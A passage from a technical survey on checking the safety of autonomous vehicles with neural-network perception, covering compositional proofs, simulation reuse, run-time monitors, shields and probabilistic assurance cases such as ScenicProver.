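When the car starts in the middle, the fourth track is more dangerous than a track with four left turns, although it has only one. Its first three segments contribute at most 0.060 to the risk, since the last track begins with the same three, so the final left turn must add at least 0.45. Presumably the right turn leaves the car in a position from which a left turn is difficult, and the straights do not correct it. An engineer who measured a single failure rate for left turns and multiplied the survival rates would miss this effect. The matrix A accounts for it by recording where each segment leaves the car.

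For arbitrary tracks made of all three segments, the any-order rule needs ε = 0.74, which gives a bound of 0.93 after only two segments. Without left turns, ε = 0.13 is enough, and the bound after four segments is 0.43, still far above the 0.069 calculated for four right turns from the middle. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the probabilities of such abstract models literally and consider the trends more useful.

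### Track segments without probabilities

The division into track segments comes from *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021). They proved a deterministic guarantee that a simulated racing car safely completes any track made of five kinds of segments: straights, 90-degree turns to either side and sharper 120-degree turns to either side.

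Each segment has a pre-region, where the car must be when it enters, and a post-region, where it must be when it leaves. The proof has two parts:

- Mode safety and progress: from every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
- Switching safety: every state in a post-region lies in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Together, these conditions cover tracks of any length. The common pre-region has the same function as φ in the any-order rule, but it is a set of states rather than a condition on probabilities. For straight track with ε = 0, the two methods use essentially the same argument.

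The pre-region has to be small for the segments to fit together. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the computed region allows 8 centimetres of sideways variation and about a third of a degree in heading, and it requires the car to be at exactly its top speed of 2.4 metres per second. It extends 24 centimetres along the track because the controller acts only ten times a second and may detect a new segment late. A synthesis program found the region by simulating the car and adjusting the boundaries until they were consistent with all the simulated runs. The researchers then enlarged the region slightly and verified the result with Verisig.

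This took far more computing than the summaries. Ivanov and colleagues divided the pre-region into 1,000 parts for each type of turn, and each part took 6 to 12 hours on average. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days if their 80-core machine ran one part per core. Straights can have any length, so the researchers used induction to prove that the car reaches a certain set of states and keeps returning to that set as the car moves forward.

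Ivanov and colleagues also accounted for errors in identifying the track segment, whereas the controller in the probabilistic racing model always knows which segment it is in. Their car has two neural controllers, one for straights and 90-degree turns and one for 120-degree turns. A mode predictor, also built from neural networks, identifies the segment type from the LiDAR scan and so determines which controller steers. A sharp turn can look exactly like a straight when the corner is beyond the scanner's 5-metre range. The proof covers the complete controller, including the times when the mode predictor is wrong.

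The proof requires a mathematical model of the LiDAR and covers only scans that this model can produce. The real-track experiments described earlier showed that reflective walls can cause scans that the model cannot produce. A table of error rates can include such scans if engineers record enough of them.

### Composition by simulation

Another alternative is to simulate each scenario separately and use the final states of one as the starting states of the next, as in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023). This method needs neither a sensor model nor a division into states.

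In one example, a car follows another to a crossing, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on with equal probability. The distance between them must stay between 5 and 15 metres. Simulations of the approach supply the starting conditions for all three continuations, so the approach does not have to be simulated again for each. The overall probability of a safe run is the probability that the approach is safe multiplied by the average probability that the continuations are safe. Simulating complete runs gave similar estimates but took 3.85 or 4.18 times as many simulation steps, depending on how the starting conditions for the continuations were sampled.

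The simulations for a scenario stop when the average of its final states has settled. This is a weak criterion for safety, because a rare final position may hardly affect the average but cause most of the failures in the next scenario. Engineers also have to simulate the crossing again if a different scenario precedes it, because the cars then arrive in different positions. A summary avoids the repeated simulation by storing the result for every possible starting state.

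*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) reuses old simulations by giving them new weights. Suppose half the simulated crossings start at 5 metres per second and half at 10, but 90 per cent of the cars leaving the previous road arrive at 10. The faster runs then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the slower ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To handle requirements that depend on earlier events, such as a rule that the car may come almost to a stop only once, the method also records how far each run has progressed towards breaking the rule.

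Pomalapally and colleagues tested this with a neural driving controller on seven routes made of straights, curves, crossings and roundabouts. They ran 1,000 simulations of each building block and compared the resulting estimates with 1,000 simulations of each complete route. Most of the 28 estimates were within 0.08 of the direct result, but one was 0.426 instead of 0.310. They attribute this error to one scenario ending in states that didn't match those in which the next was simulated. Weighting the simulations can't reveal what happens at a crossing entered at 15 metres per second if none of the simulated crossings start at that speed.

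The errors also tended to make the system look safer than it was in the direct simulations. For the two safety rules on the five routes with a fixed order, nine of the ten estimates were too optimistic, by up to 0.078. These estimates are not independent evidence because they share simulations, but engineers who use the method should still check it against some complete runs.

The advantage comes entirely from reuse, since the two methods were about equally accurate when given the same total computing time for a single route. Neither simulation method covers an unpredictable order the way the any-order rule does, because each estimate is for a given route or for a random choice with known probabilities.

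### Who chooses the scenarios?

In the method by Watson and colleagues, a domain expert lists the conditions and supplies a set of labelled images for each. The any-order bound covers every sequence of the listed conditions, but not conditions missing from the list, such as snow. Detecting that the vehicle has encountered an unlisted condition requires a separate check, like the one by Peper and colleagues.

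A listed condition may also be too broad. The "dark" images could include both floodlit and unlit taxiways, and the dark table would then be another average that hides a more dangerous case. The model uses the same error rates whenever the condition and state are the same. Engineers can test this assumption by dividing a set of images further and checking whether the error rates differ.

Each time engineers divide the images by another condition, fewer are left for each table. A table that counts position and heading together has 225 entries. Distinguishing bright from dark, wet from dry, new markings from worn ones and summer from winter gives 16 combinations, each with its own table, for a total of 3,600 entries. Many of the dangerous mistakes would then have few examples or none, and the confidence intervals would be wide. It therefore makes sense to separate conditions only if the network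 behaves differently under them.

The expert also chooses how long each scenario lasts. If every scenario lasts 20 steps, no sequence of them can represent an aircraft that passes through a shadow for five steps. Shorter scenarios would cover this case, but they might loosen the any-order bound because it would assume the worst permitted start more often.

### Gradual change

Watson and colleagues assume that conditions change in discrete steps, and they leave continuous change to future work. A model that switches between bright and dark, for example, does not capture the gradual fading of light at dusk.

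One-step scenarios would cover some gradual changes. Suppose that every error rate at dusk is a weighted average of the bright and dark rates, with weights that shift as it gets darker. Each step is then equivalent to a random choice between a bright step and a dark one, so the risk cannot exceed that of the worst order of one-step scenarios. Engineers can calculate a bound on this risk for k steps by working backwards, as a model checker does for an IMDP:

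wₖ(s) = max over e of [ bₑ(s) + Σ Aₑ(s, s′) wₖ₋₁(s′) ], with w₀(s) = 0.

Here Aₑ and bₑ summarize one step in condition e. The formula uses the more dangerous condition in every state at every step, so it also covers light that changes in the least favourable way.

However, the error rates at dusk need not lie between the other two, because a low sun can shine straight into the camera, which may be worse than either full daylight or darkness. Glare caused similar trouble in the landing study by Li and colleagues. Engineers would therefore need labelled images taken at dusk, with the sun at several angles, before they could rely on the bound.

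## What can be checked while the system is running?

The calculations so far all take place before the vehicle moves, and conditions during operation may violate their assumptions. The vehicle can check some of these assumptions on board without access to its actual state, using the images, the values inside the network, and the record of past estimates and commands.

### The weakest assumption as a run-time monitor

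The weakest assumption over estimates alone is a small state machine that monitors the network's outputs. For the taxiing model with three position classes, it has seven states. It starts in the state for "centre, heading straight" and changes state with each new estimate. If the current state does not permit an estimate, the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller acts on that estimate. For example, after a right turn from the centre line, the monitor accepts only the three estimates that produce a left turn.

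Păsăreanu and colleagues added the monitor to a PRISM model of the taxiing system and confirmed that the aircraft never reaches the error state in the model. Because this model has the same dynamics as the one from which they derived the monitor, the check confirms that they constructed the monitor correctly but gives no evidence about how a real aircraft would move.

A monitor that always stopped the aircraft immediately would also pass this check, so they calculated how often theirs stops it. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. With the error rates in the published code, the monitor stops the aircraft within two estimates in 7.7 per cent of runs, within five in 27 per cent and within ten in 49 per cent.

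In the model, each of these stops prevents a command that would have taken the aircraft off the taxiway or past the permitted angle, so the probability of a stop equals the probability that the same aircraft would fail without a monitor. The figures are higher than those from the five-class model because, with only three classes, one wrong turn takes the aircraft into the class beside the edge.

### How the monitor works without the true position

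This is probably because the known start and the past estimates fix the aircraft's position in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not give this explanation, but their results fit it. When they include the actuals in the assumption, exactly one actual follows each permitted estimate. Even with finer position classes, the monitor still has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach.

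This explanation also shows how much the monitor depends on the model, which assumes that past commands determine the aircraft's position. Wind and uneven ground push a real aircraft off course, so it needs a camera. If the assumption were true, the aircraft could steer by its past commands alone.

When the aircraft drifts, the monitor can fail in two ways:

- It can miss a danger. Suppose wind pushes the aircraft right of centre while the monitor is still in the state for "centre, heading straight", which permits every estimate. If the network reports "centre, heading left", the controller turns right and the aircraft leaves the taxiway without an alarm.
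- It can reject a correct estimate. Suppose the monitor is in the state for "right of centre, heading straight", but the aircraft has drifted to the left. The correct estimate, "left of centre, heading straight", makes the controller turn right, so the monitor stops the aircraft.

Engineers can include drift in the model, but then there may be no estimate that the monitor can safely permit, as in the earlier example with gusts. A second sensor that sometimes supplies the true position would let the monitor correct its state.

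### Guards on single images

A run-time guard checks images one at a time and rejects those the network is likely to misread. In their probabilistic study, Păsăreanu and colleagues built a guard for TaxiNet from the values of its neurons. They ran the network on 5,554 labelled images and recorded the values of all 160 neurons in its three dense layers. They counted an image as misread if the position error exceeded 1 metre or the heading error exceeded 5 degrees.

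A tool called Prophecy then built decision trees that separate the misread images from the rest. Each path through a tree gives a rule that classifies the network's output as wrong when certain neurons have values in certain ranges. One rule has eight conditions and covers 755 images, all of them misread. The team used only rules that covered many images.

The network already computes these neuron values, so the guard adds little computation. Unlike the confusion matrix, the guard requires access to the network's internals.

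Of the 11,108 images in the main test set, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed the guard. The failure probabilities in the table come from running the taxiing model with the published error rates.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
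| Failure within 3 movements | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Failure within 29 movements | 47% | about 27% |

Over three movements, the risk of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.91 to 0.40 per cent, and the risk of a heading error falls from 1.7 to 0.76 per cent.

The guard is a crude filter that caught only about a third of the images with a wrong heading class, and the network had classified 42 per cent of the rejected images correctly. The failure risk still falls by more than half at first because the guard happens to remove some of the most harmful mistakes. For example, the network classifies a right heading as "left" in 10.7 per cent of all images with that heading, but in only 4.8 per cent of those that pass the guard. This mistake causes most of the second wrong turns to the right in the earlier two-step calculation.

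When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If the failures are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Over 30 steps, the probability of aborting is about one in a million.

That figure is probably far too low, because mistakes tend to persist from one image to the next. In the extreme case, where all ten images always pass or fail together, the aircraft would abort at 17.9 per cent of steps. We cannot tell from the pass rate alone which case is closer to the truth. In the model, the aircraft also stays in place while the camera takes new images, but a real aircraft would keep rolling.

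The model uses the same pass rate in every state, although the counts show that 95 per cent of images with a left heading pass and only 79 per cent of those with a straight heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

### Inverse perception contracts

A guard either accepts an estimate or discards it. An inverse perception contract is more informative because it shows how far the estimate might be from the truth. It reverses an ordinary perception contract, giving the set of possible true values for each estimate.

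Sun and colleagues learn such a contract from pairs of estimates and true values. A small neural network takes the vehicle's own state and the estimate, and returns the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ones, because an ellipsoid that covered the whole room would always contain the true value but would not be useful.

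They tested the method on a real quadcopter, 36 centimetres wide, that had to find a landing pad with its camera. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position, so only the pad's position was uncertain. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised. To land safely, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a 10 × 10 × 5 centimetre box at the pad.

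The landing procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the position of the pad and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid is too large to fit in the box, fly towards its centre, stop at its surface and measure again. Stopping there avoids hitting the pad, which could be anywhere inside.
3. If the ellipsoid fits, fly to the horizontal centre of the ellipsoid at the height of its top, and switch off the motors.

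If the pad is inside the final ellipsoid, this point must lie within the permitted box. With the learned contract, the quadcopter landed safely in all ten runs. A baseline that always used a tiny ellipsoid, and so relied on its first measurement, failed in nine of ten.

Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the true value, but the bound is probably too loose to be useful here. One of its terms grows with the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of training samples. The network has at least 8,192 parameters, and there were only 5,000 samples.

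The test flights are better evidence. In flights with about 300 measurements each, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19 per cent of cases under the training conditions. (One miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent, so this figure must come from a longer flight.) When the team made the camera images lag further behind the motion-capture data, the miss rate rose in stages to 11.05 per cent. The ellipsoids were small enough to be useful, but they did not account for a delay that was absent from the training data.

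The procedure is also not guaranteed to finish, because a new measurement may be no better than the last. The quadcopter could keep measuring until its battery runs low.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Unlike a quadcopter, a car in traffic can't wait for a better measurement. Miao and colleagues therefore compute the set of states the car may be in and control it as if it were in the most dangerous one. If the car may be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres behind another, it brakes as if the distance were 12 metres.

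They tested this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. One network detects the vehicle ahead and another detects the lane. To find the possible states, they trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, on 5,000 pairs of an estimate and the actual state. Running it several times on one estimate gives different states, which form the set. A risk function then ranks them by how close the car is to a collision, to leaving its lane or to facing across the road. The controller receives the values that perfect perception would report for the riskiest state.

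Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays within an invariant set of safe states if three conditions hold:

- With perfect perception, the controller keeps the car in the invariant set.
- The set of possible states always contains the actual.
- Any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

The chosen state is at least as risky as the actual state, and the command is safe for the chosen state, so by the third condition it is also safe for the actual state.

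The third condition suits braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 12 metres is also safe at 20. It is harder to meet for steering. Suppose the lane extends 2 metres to either side of its centre, and the car may be either 1.5 metres left of the centre or 1.4 metres right of it. The left position is riskier, so the controller steers right. If this moves the car by 1 metre and the car was really on the right, it ends up 2.4 metres from the centre, outside the lane. A ranking by distance from the lane edge therefore breaks the condition whenever the possible positions lie on both sides of the centre. The weights in the study's risk function were chosen by trial and error, and the study does not prove that they satisfy the condition.

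The experiment combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers in 54 scenarios. All were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

Success depended strongly on the controller. The correction prevented failure in 6 of 15 scenarios with the first controller, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third, although perception and the method for computing the sets were the same. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the actual value lay outside the computed set. In a separate test, the set contained the actual value in 91.2 per cent of cases, so many of the successful runs probably included such moments too, and the theorem would not explain why those runs were safe.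 The controller may recover from an occasional miss, as in the landing study by Li and colleagues.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) also checks commands against a set of possible states. It is designed for images that an attacker has altered, and its guarantee covers a class of systems with a single control input.

### Weighing the possible states

The set contains improbable states as well as likely ones, and there may be no command that is acceptable in all of them. Scarbro and Mangal address this with a shield, a program that blocks any command whose probability of being safe is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. The shield updates the probability of each state after every command and estimate.

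Because the network's error rates are known only as ranges, the shield computes a range for each state's probability. In a two-state example from the study, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then returns an estimate that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the least favourable case, the new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

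If a command is safe only in state 1, a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a taxiing model with TaxiNet's error rates and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every command. The table shows results over 20 steps, with each shield's threshold set for the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
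|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the current estimate | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| uses the history and exact error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| uses the history and ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield had the lowest failure rate only because it blocked every run that did not fail. A shield that uses the set of possible states but not their probabilities did no better, since it blocked almost every run at the first step. In a comparison using simulated perception data, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. At a lower confidence level, it completed 25 per cent of runs safely, but most of the others failed.

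The shield with ranges has a formal guarantee, which weakens with every step. If each permitted command is safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability of a safe run over 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The shield also requires so much computation that it was impractical for the two larger of the study's four test problems.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions, such as those about the starting state, the sensor noise and the vehicle's dynamics. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate monitor for each assumption. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a composition function combines these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

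If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them. Two confidences of 0.9 then give 0.81, which is exact if the assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, for example because of fog, the true probability is 0.9, so the product is conservative. With redundant sensors, only one of which has to work, assuming independence gives too high an estimate when failures share a cause. The estimate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but if the sensors always fail together, the true probability is only 0.9.

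The combined confidence can predict safety only if each monitor is calibrated, so that an assumption holds in about 80 per cent of cases where its monitor outputs 0.8. Violating the assumptions must also be dangerous in practice. A vehicle can violate an assumption and remain safe, which makes low confidence a false alarm.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One was a version of Mountain Car in which the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded in only 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle in only 6 per cent, so the assumptions were good predictors of safety.

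Each monitor's score is the probability that it gives a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and their product scored 0.82. A function fitted to joint data from both monitors scored 0.92 on the underwater vehicle but only 0.76 on the car.

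The product was sometimes overconfident. When the researchers grouped the cases by reported confidence, at least one group in each system had confidence about 18 percentage points above the actual share of safe outcomes. More cautious calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where the monitor remained overconfident at its highest values. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety.

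### A fail-safe has to be safe to enter

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can respond safely. The usual approach in robotics is run-time assurance. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this as pairing a capable but uncertified controller with a verified safety controller that takes over when necessary. Some later designs check at run time whether the fallback is safe, so engineers do not have to verify it in advance. In either case, a fallback that steers by the same camera and network may fail for the same reason as the main controller.

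The fallback also has to work from the state in which the alarm occurs. The taxiing monitor assumes that the aircraft stops at once. If stopping took one more step, during which the aircraft rolled straight ahead, an aircraft right of centre and heading right would leave the taxiway. To prevent this, the monitor would have to stop the aircraft earlier, on the centre line, before the first wrong turn. With the published error rates, the network triggers such a turn on 34 per cent of images taken on the centre line, so about a third of runs would end at the first image, making the monitor almost unusable with this network.

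When engineers compute the weakest assumption, they can add the stopping manoeuvre to the dynamics and treat a failed stop as an error. The result would show whether the fallback is adequate before anyone builds the monitor. The same applies to a shield that blocks every command, because the vehicle is still moving and needs a manoeuvre that is safe from wherever it is.

The monitor's own inputs may also be wrong. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), existing guarantees assume that the monitor's estimates are exact or have random errors with known rates. An attacker who controls the inputs can cause errors when they do the most harm, so a measured error rate no longer limits the risk. The taxiing monitor is an exception. Its guarantee does not depend on how the estimates arise, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every image, as long as the aircraft moves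 as the model predicts.

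## How can proofs, tests and supplier guarantees be combined in one argument?

A vehicle's safety argument may combine run-time checks with a proof that the control code is correct, simulator tests of the network and the radar accuracy stated in the manufacturer's data sheet. A regulator needs a single claim about the whole vehicle and the reasons to believe it. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence.

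*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds assurance cases for systems with learned components and calculates a probability for the final claim. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes that a simulator runs. The paper's motivating example is a rule that a car with automatic emergency braking must stay at least x metres from the car in front in at least y per cent of cases, with confidence z.

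### Contracts and evidence

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A run of the system satisfies the contract if G holds or A does not. For example, the radar's contract in the braking study assumes that the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide and guarantees that the reported distance is within 0.1 metres of the true distance at every step. If the vehicle in front is a motorcycle, the assumption is false, so the radar satisfies the contract whatever distance it reports. The perception contracts described earlier can serve as the guarantee of a perception module.

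Evidence for a contract comes from a verification procedure, which takes a distribution of runs and a confidence c and returns a number p. The procedure is sound if

Pr [ p ≤ Pr(a run satisfies the contract) ] ≥ c.

So p is a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, and c is the confidence in that bound, as in the nested guarantee described earlier. ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence:

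- Tests: the tool simulates a fixed number of runs, counts how many satisfy the contract, and takes the lower limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval as p.
- Proofs: if Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof of the contract, p is 1 at any confidence. Otherwise p is 0.
- Assumptions: the engineer enters p and c directly, for instance from a data sheet or from tests elsewhere.

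Some results from other methods do not have this form. The 47 per cent failure probability calculated for TaxiNet has no confidence attached, so it cannot be used in the argument. A conformal bound must first be converted, because its single probability averages over both the recorded data and the new run. For example, if the average failure probability is at most 0.1 per cent, the failure probability given a particular dataset can exceed 1 per cent for at most a tenth of possible datasets. This gives p = 0.99 at 90 per cent confidence.

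### Adding up the failure probabilities

Suppose the perception module satisfies its contract with probability at least 0.99 and the braking system with probability at least 0.98, each at 99.9 per cent confidence. At least one of the two contracts fails with probability at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so both hold with probability at least 0.97. In general, bounds p₁ and p₂ with confidences c₁ and c₂ give

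p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c = c₁c₂.

The confidence here is 0.999², or about 99.8 per cent. The bound on p holds even if the two components tend to fail together, because it uses the union bound. The table shows how this bound falls as the number of components grows, if each component has a bound of 0.99 at 99.9 per cent confidence.

| Components | Bound for the system | Value if failures were independent | Confidence |
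|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 90.5% |

For ten components, the rule gives a bound only slightly lower than assuming independence would. The bound is low because the ten chances of failure add up. Guaranteeing 0.99 for the whole system would require a bound of 0.999 for each component, which takes 6,905 test runs per component even if no run fails. A proved component has p = 1, so it doesn't lower the bound.

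Joining two components in this way is called composition. The same arithmetic applies to conjunction, which requires one component to satisfy two contracts at once, and to strong merge, which keeps both guarantees only where both assumptions hold. Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one that follows from it, and p does not change. The tool Pacti computes most of the resulting contracts. If it cannot confirm a refinement, the engineer can supply a proof in Lean.

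### Testing only where the proof does not apply

Vin and colleagues add a new operator, weak merge, for contracts that cover different conditions. Suppose C₁ applies in clear weather and C₂ in all other weather. If a share q of runs takes place in clear weather, the merged contract holds with probability at least

q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂.

Suppose a proof shows that the system meets its safety requirement in clear weather, which occurs with probability q = 0.35, and tests show that it does so with probability at least 0.93 in all other conditions. The overall probability of meeting the requirement is then at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 0.955.

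Engineers may not know q exactly, so ScenicProver estimates the combined probability by sampling. It draws the conditions for a run and checks whether the proved contract covers them. If so, it counts the run as a success without simulating it, and otherwise it simulates the run. This saves time only if the starting conditions determine which contract applies, as they do when the weather stays the same throughout a run.

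### The braking and drone studies

The car in the braking study has three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the accuracy of the third sensor, a camera with a learned perception system. A filter outputs the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 30 metres and the radar and laser report 30.05 and 29.93, the median lies between these two values whatever the camera reports.

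A Lean proof uses this property to show that perception is accurate whenever both manufacturers' guarantees apply. Both apply in 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so all the testing time can go to the other 65 per cent. Another proof shows that the controller brakes fully when the reported distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car by a stated amount with probability 0.99, at 99.9 per cent confidence. A final proof derives the safe distance from these contracts.

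In the drone study, a quadcopter flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer to either surface when it is too far away. It estimates its position in two ways, from satellite signals and from a combination of camera and motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume that the satellite estimate is accurate to within 0.3 metres when reception is good, and that the camera and motion estimate is equally accurate in wind of at most 6 metres per second. They also assume a limit on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands in moderate wind. All these conditions hold in 53 per cent of the simulated scenes.

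The table compares the guaranteed probabilities after eight hours of simulation for each method.

| Study | Whole-system testing | Combined evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

In the drone study, no simulated run violated the contract, so at this confidence level the lower bound on the probability of satisfying it is 0.001^(1/n) for n successful runs. Whole-system testing used 1,752 simulated runs, which gives a bound of 0.9961. The combined analysis used 1,738 simulated runs and counted another 1,980 as successes because the proof covered them, which gives 0.9981. Including the proof halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent.

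The braking result is harder to interpret. Vin and colleagues report that the combined analysis achieved more in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. However, their published assurance case shows that the baseline tested whether perception stayed within 0.1 metres of the truth, rather than directly testing the distance between the cars. This gave a bound of 92.55 per cent, which was combined with the same assumption about the brakes to get 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55 per cent. One inaccurate reading fails this test even if the car keeps its distance. Counting actual violations of the distance limit might have given a higher bound than either method.

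The failure rates also differ, with perception violating its contract in 6.1 per cent of the baseline's valid runs but only 3.6 per cent of the runs in the combined analysis, including those that the proof counted as successes. Both analyses used the same perception system in the same mix of conditions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes break its guarantee in conditions where the proof relies on it, or the two sets of simulations may have differed in some other way. If the rates had been equal, the additional runs would have raised the bound by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.

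### Proofs written by an AI system

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took a long time. For the drone study, which is similarly complex, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement of each theorem from the contracts, and Lean checks the proof, so the engineers do not have to trust the AI system. Agents like this could remove much of the labour that such proofs have required.

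Lean does not check whether the theorem describes the real vehicle. The braking theorem, for example, assumes that the car in front never slows down faster than the car behind can brake. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the assumption fails, so the run satisfies the contract even if the second car crashes into the first.

### What the final probability depends on

ScenicProver multiplies the confidences because it assumes that all the evidence is independent. This assumption can fail when one set of simulations supplies evidence for several contracts, but the effect is negligible. Without independence, we add the chances that each bound is wrong, so two bounds at 99.9 per cent give a joint confidence of 99.8 per cent instead of 99.8001 per cent.

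An inaccurate simulator is a much larger problem, because it can invalidate all the test results. Vin and colleagues claim soundness only for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their studies also contain no perception network. Each simulated sensor adds an error to the true value, and in the braking study the camera's error is a small amount of random noise. The studies therefore show how to combine evidence but don't measure how safe a real vision system is.

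The probability also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose perception fails in 5.4 per cent of runs outside the sensors' rated conditions and never inside them. If 65 per cent of runs are outside those conditions, the overall failure rate is 3.5 per cent. In a rainier region, where 90 per cent of runs are outside them, the rate is 4.9 per cent.

Supplier guarantees can matter just as much. The drone proof treats the assumed limits on sensor and movement errors as certain. If errors exceeded one of these limits in 0.4 per cent of runs under rated conditions, the guaranteed probability would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which is the entire advantage over whole-system testing. Engineers can assign a lower probability to a guarantee they do not fully trust, but they need some basis for choosing that probability.

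Vin and colleagues argue that after a change, a compositional analysis only has to recheck the affected components. This works for proofs that hold in every possible run, but not for test results, because the combination rule requires all the bounds to refer to the same distribution of runs, and a new controller changes that distribution. Strictly, engineers would then have to repeat the perception tests even if the perception module had not changed, as they would with a conformal bound.

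### Which assumptions do guarantees usually rest on?

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on control, verification and run-time assurance for systems that combine software with physical processes. The researchers labelled each assumption by hand with one or more categories. The table shows each category's share of the labels.

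| Category | Share | What the assumptions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the mathematical form of the model and its match with the real system |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, people, faults, and tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | starting states, timing, and the limits of motors and brakes |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | noise, missing measurements and detection errors |

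Safety guarantees were the most common in the survey, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for them than for performance guarantees. The survey suggests that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and most concerned properties that result from training, such as a limit on how quickly the output changes with the input. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states.

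These shares show how often papers state an assumption, not how much depends on it. The survey may also have counted some assumptions about perception under its broad modelling label, and its selection of papers probably under-represents perception research. Still, it points to a practical gap, because an engineer can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. One of its positive examples is a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive steps, a limit that a vehicle can check by counting missing measurements while it operates.

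Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on noise, delays and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee changes as these limits tighten or loosen. They also recommend reporting probabilities in the same nested form that ScenicProver uses. ScenicProver's assurance cases label every contract that an engineer has assumed, but they cannot list assumptions hidden in the simulator.

### What do aviation regulators ask for?

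The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was developing guidance on machine learning before tools like ScenicProver were proposed. Its 2021 guidance develops the idea of learning assurance, meaning evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished software. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that a system trained on sampled data also performs adequately on new data in operation.

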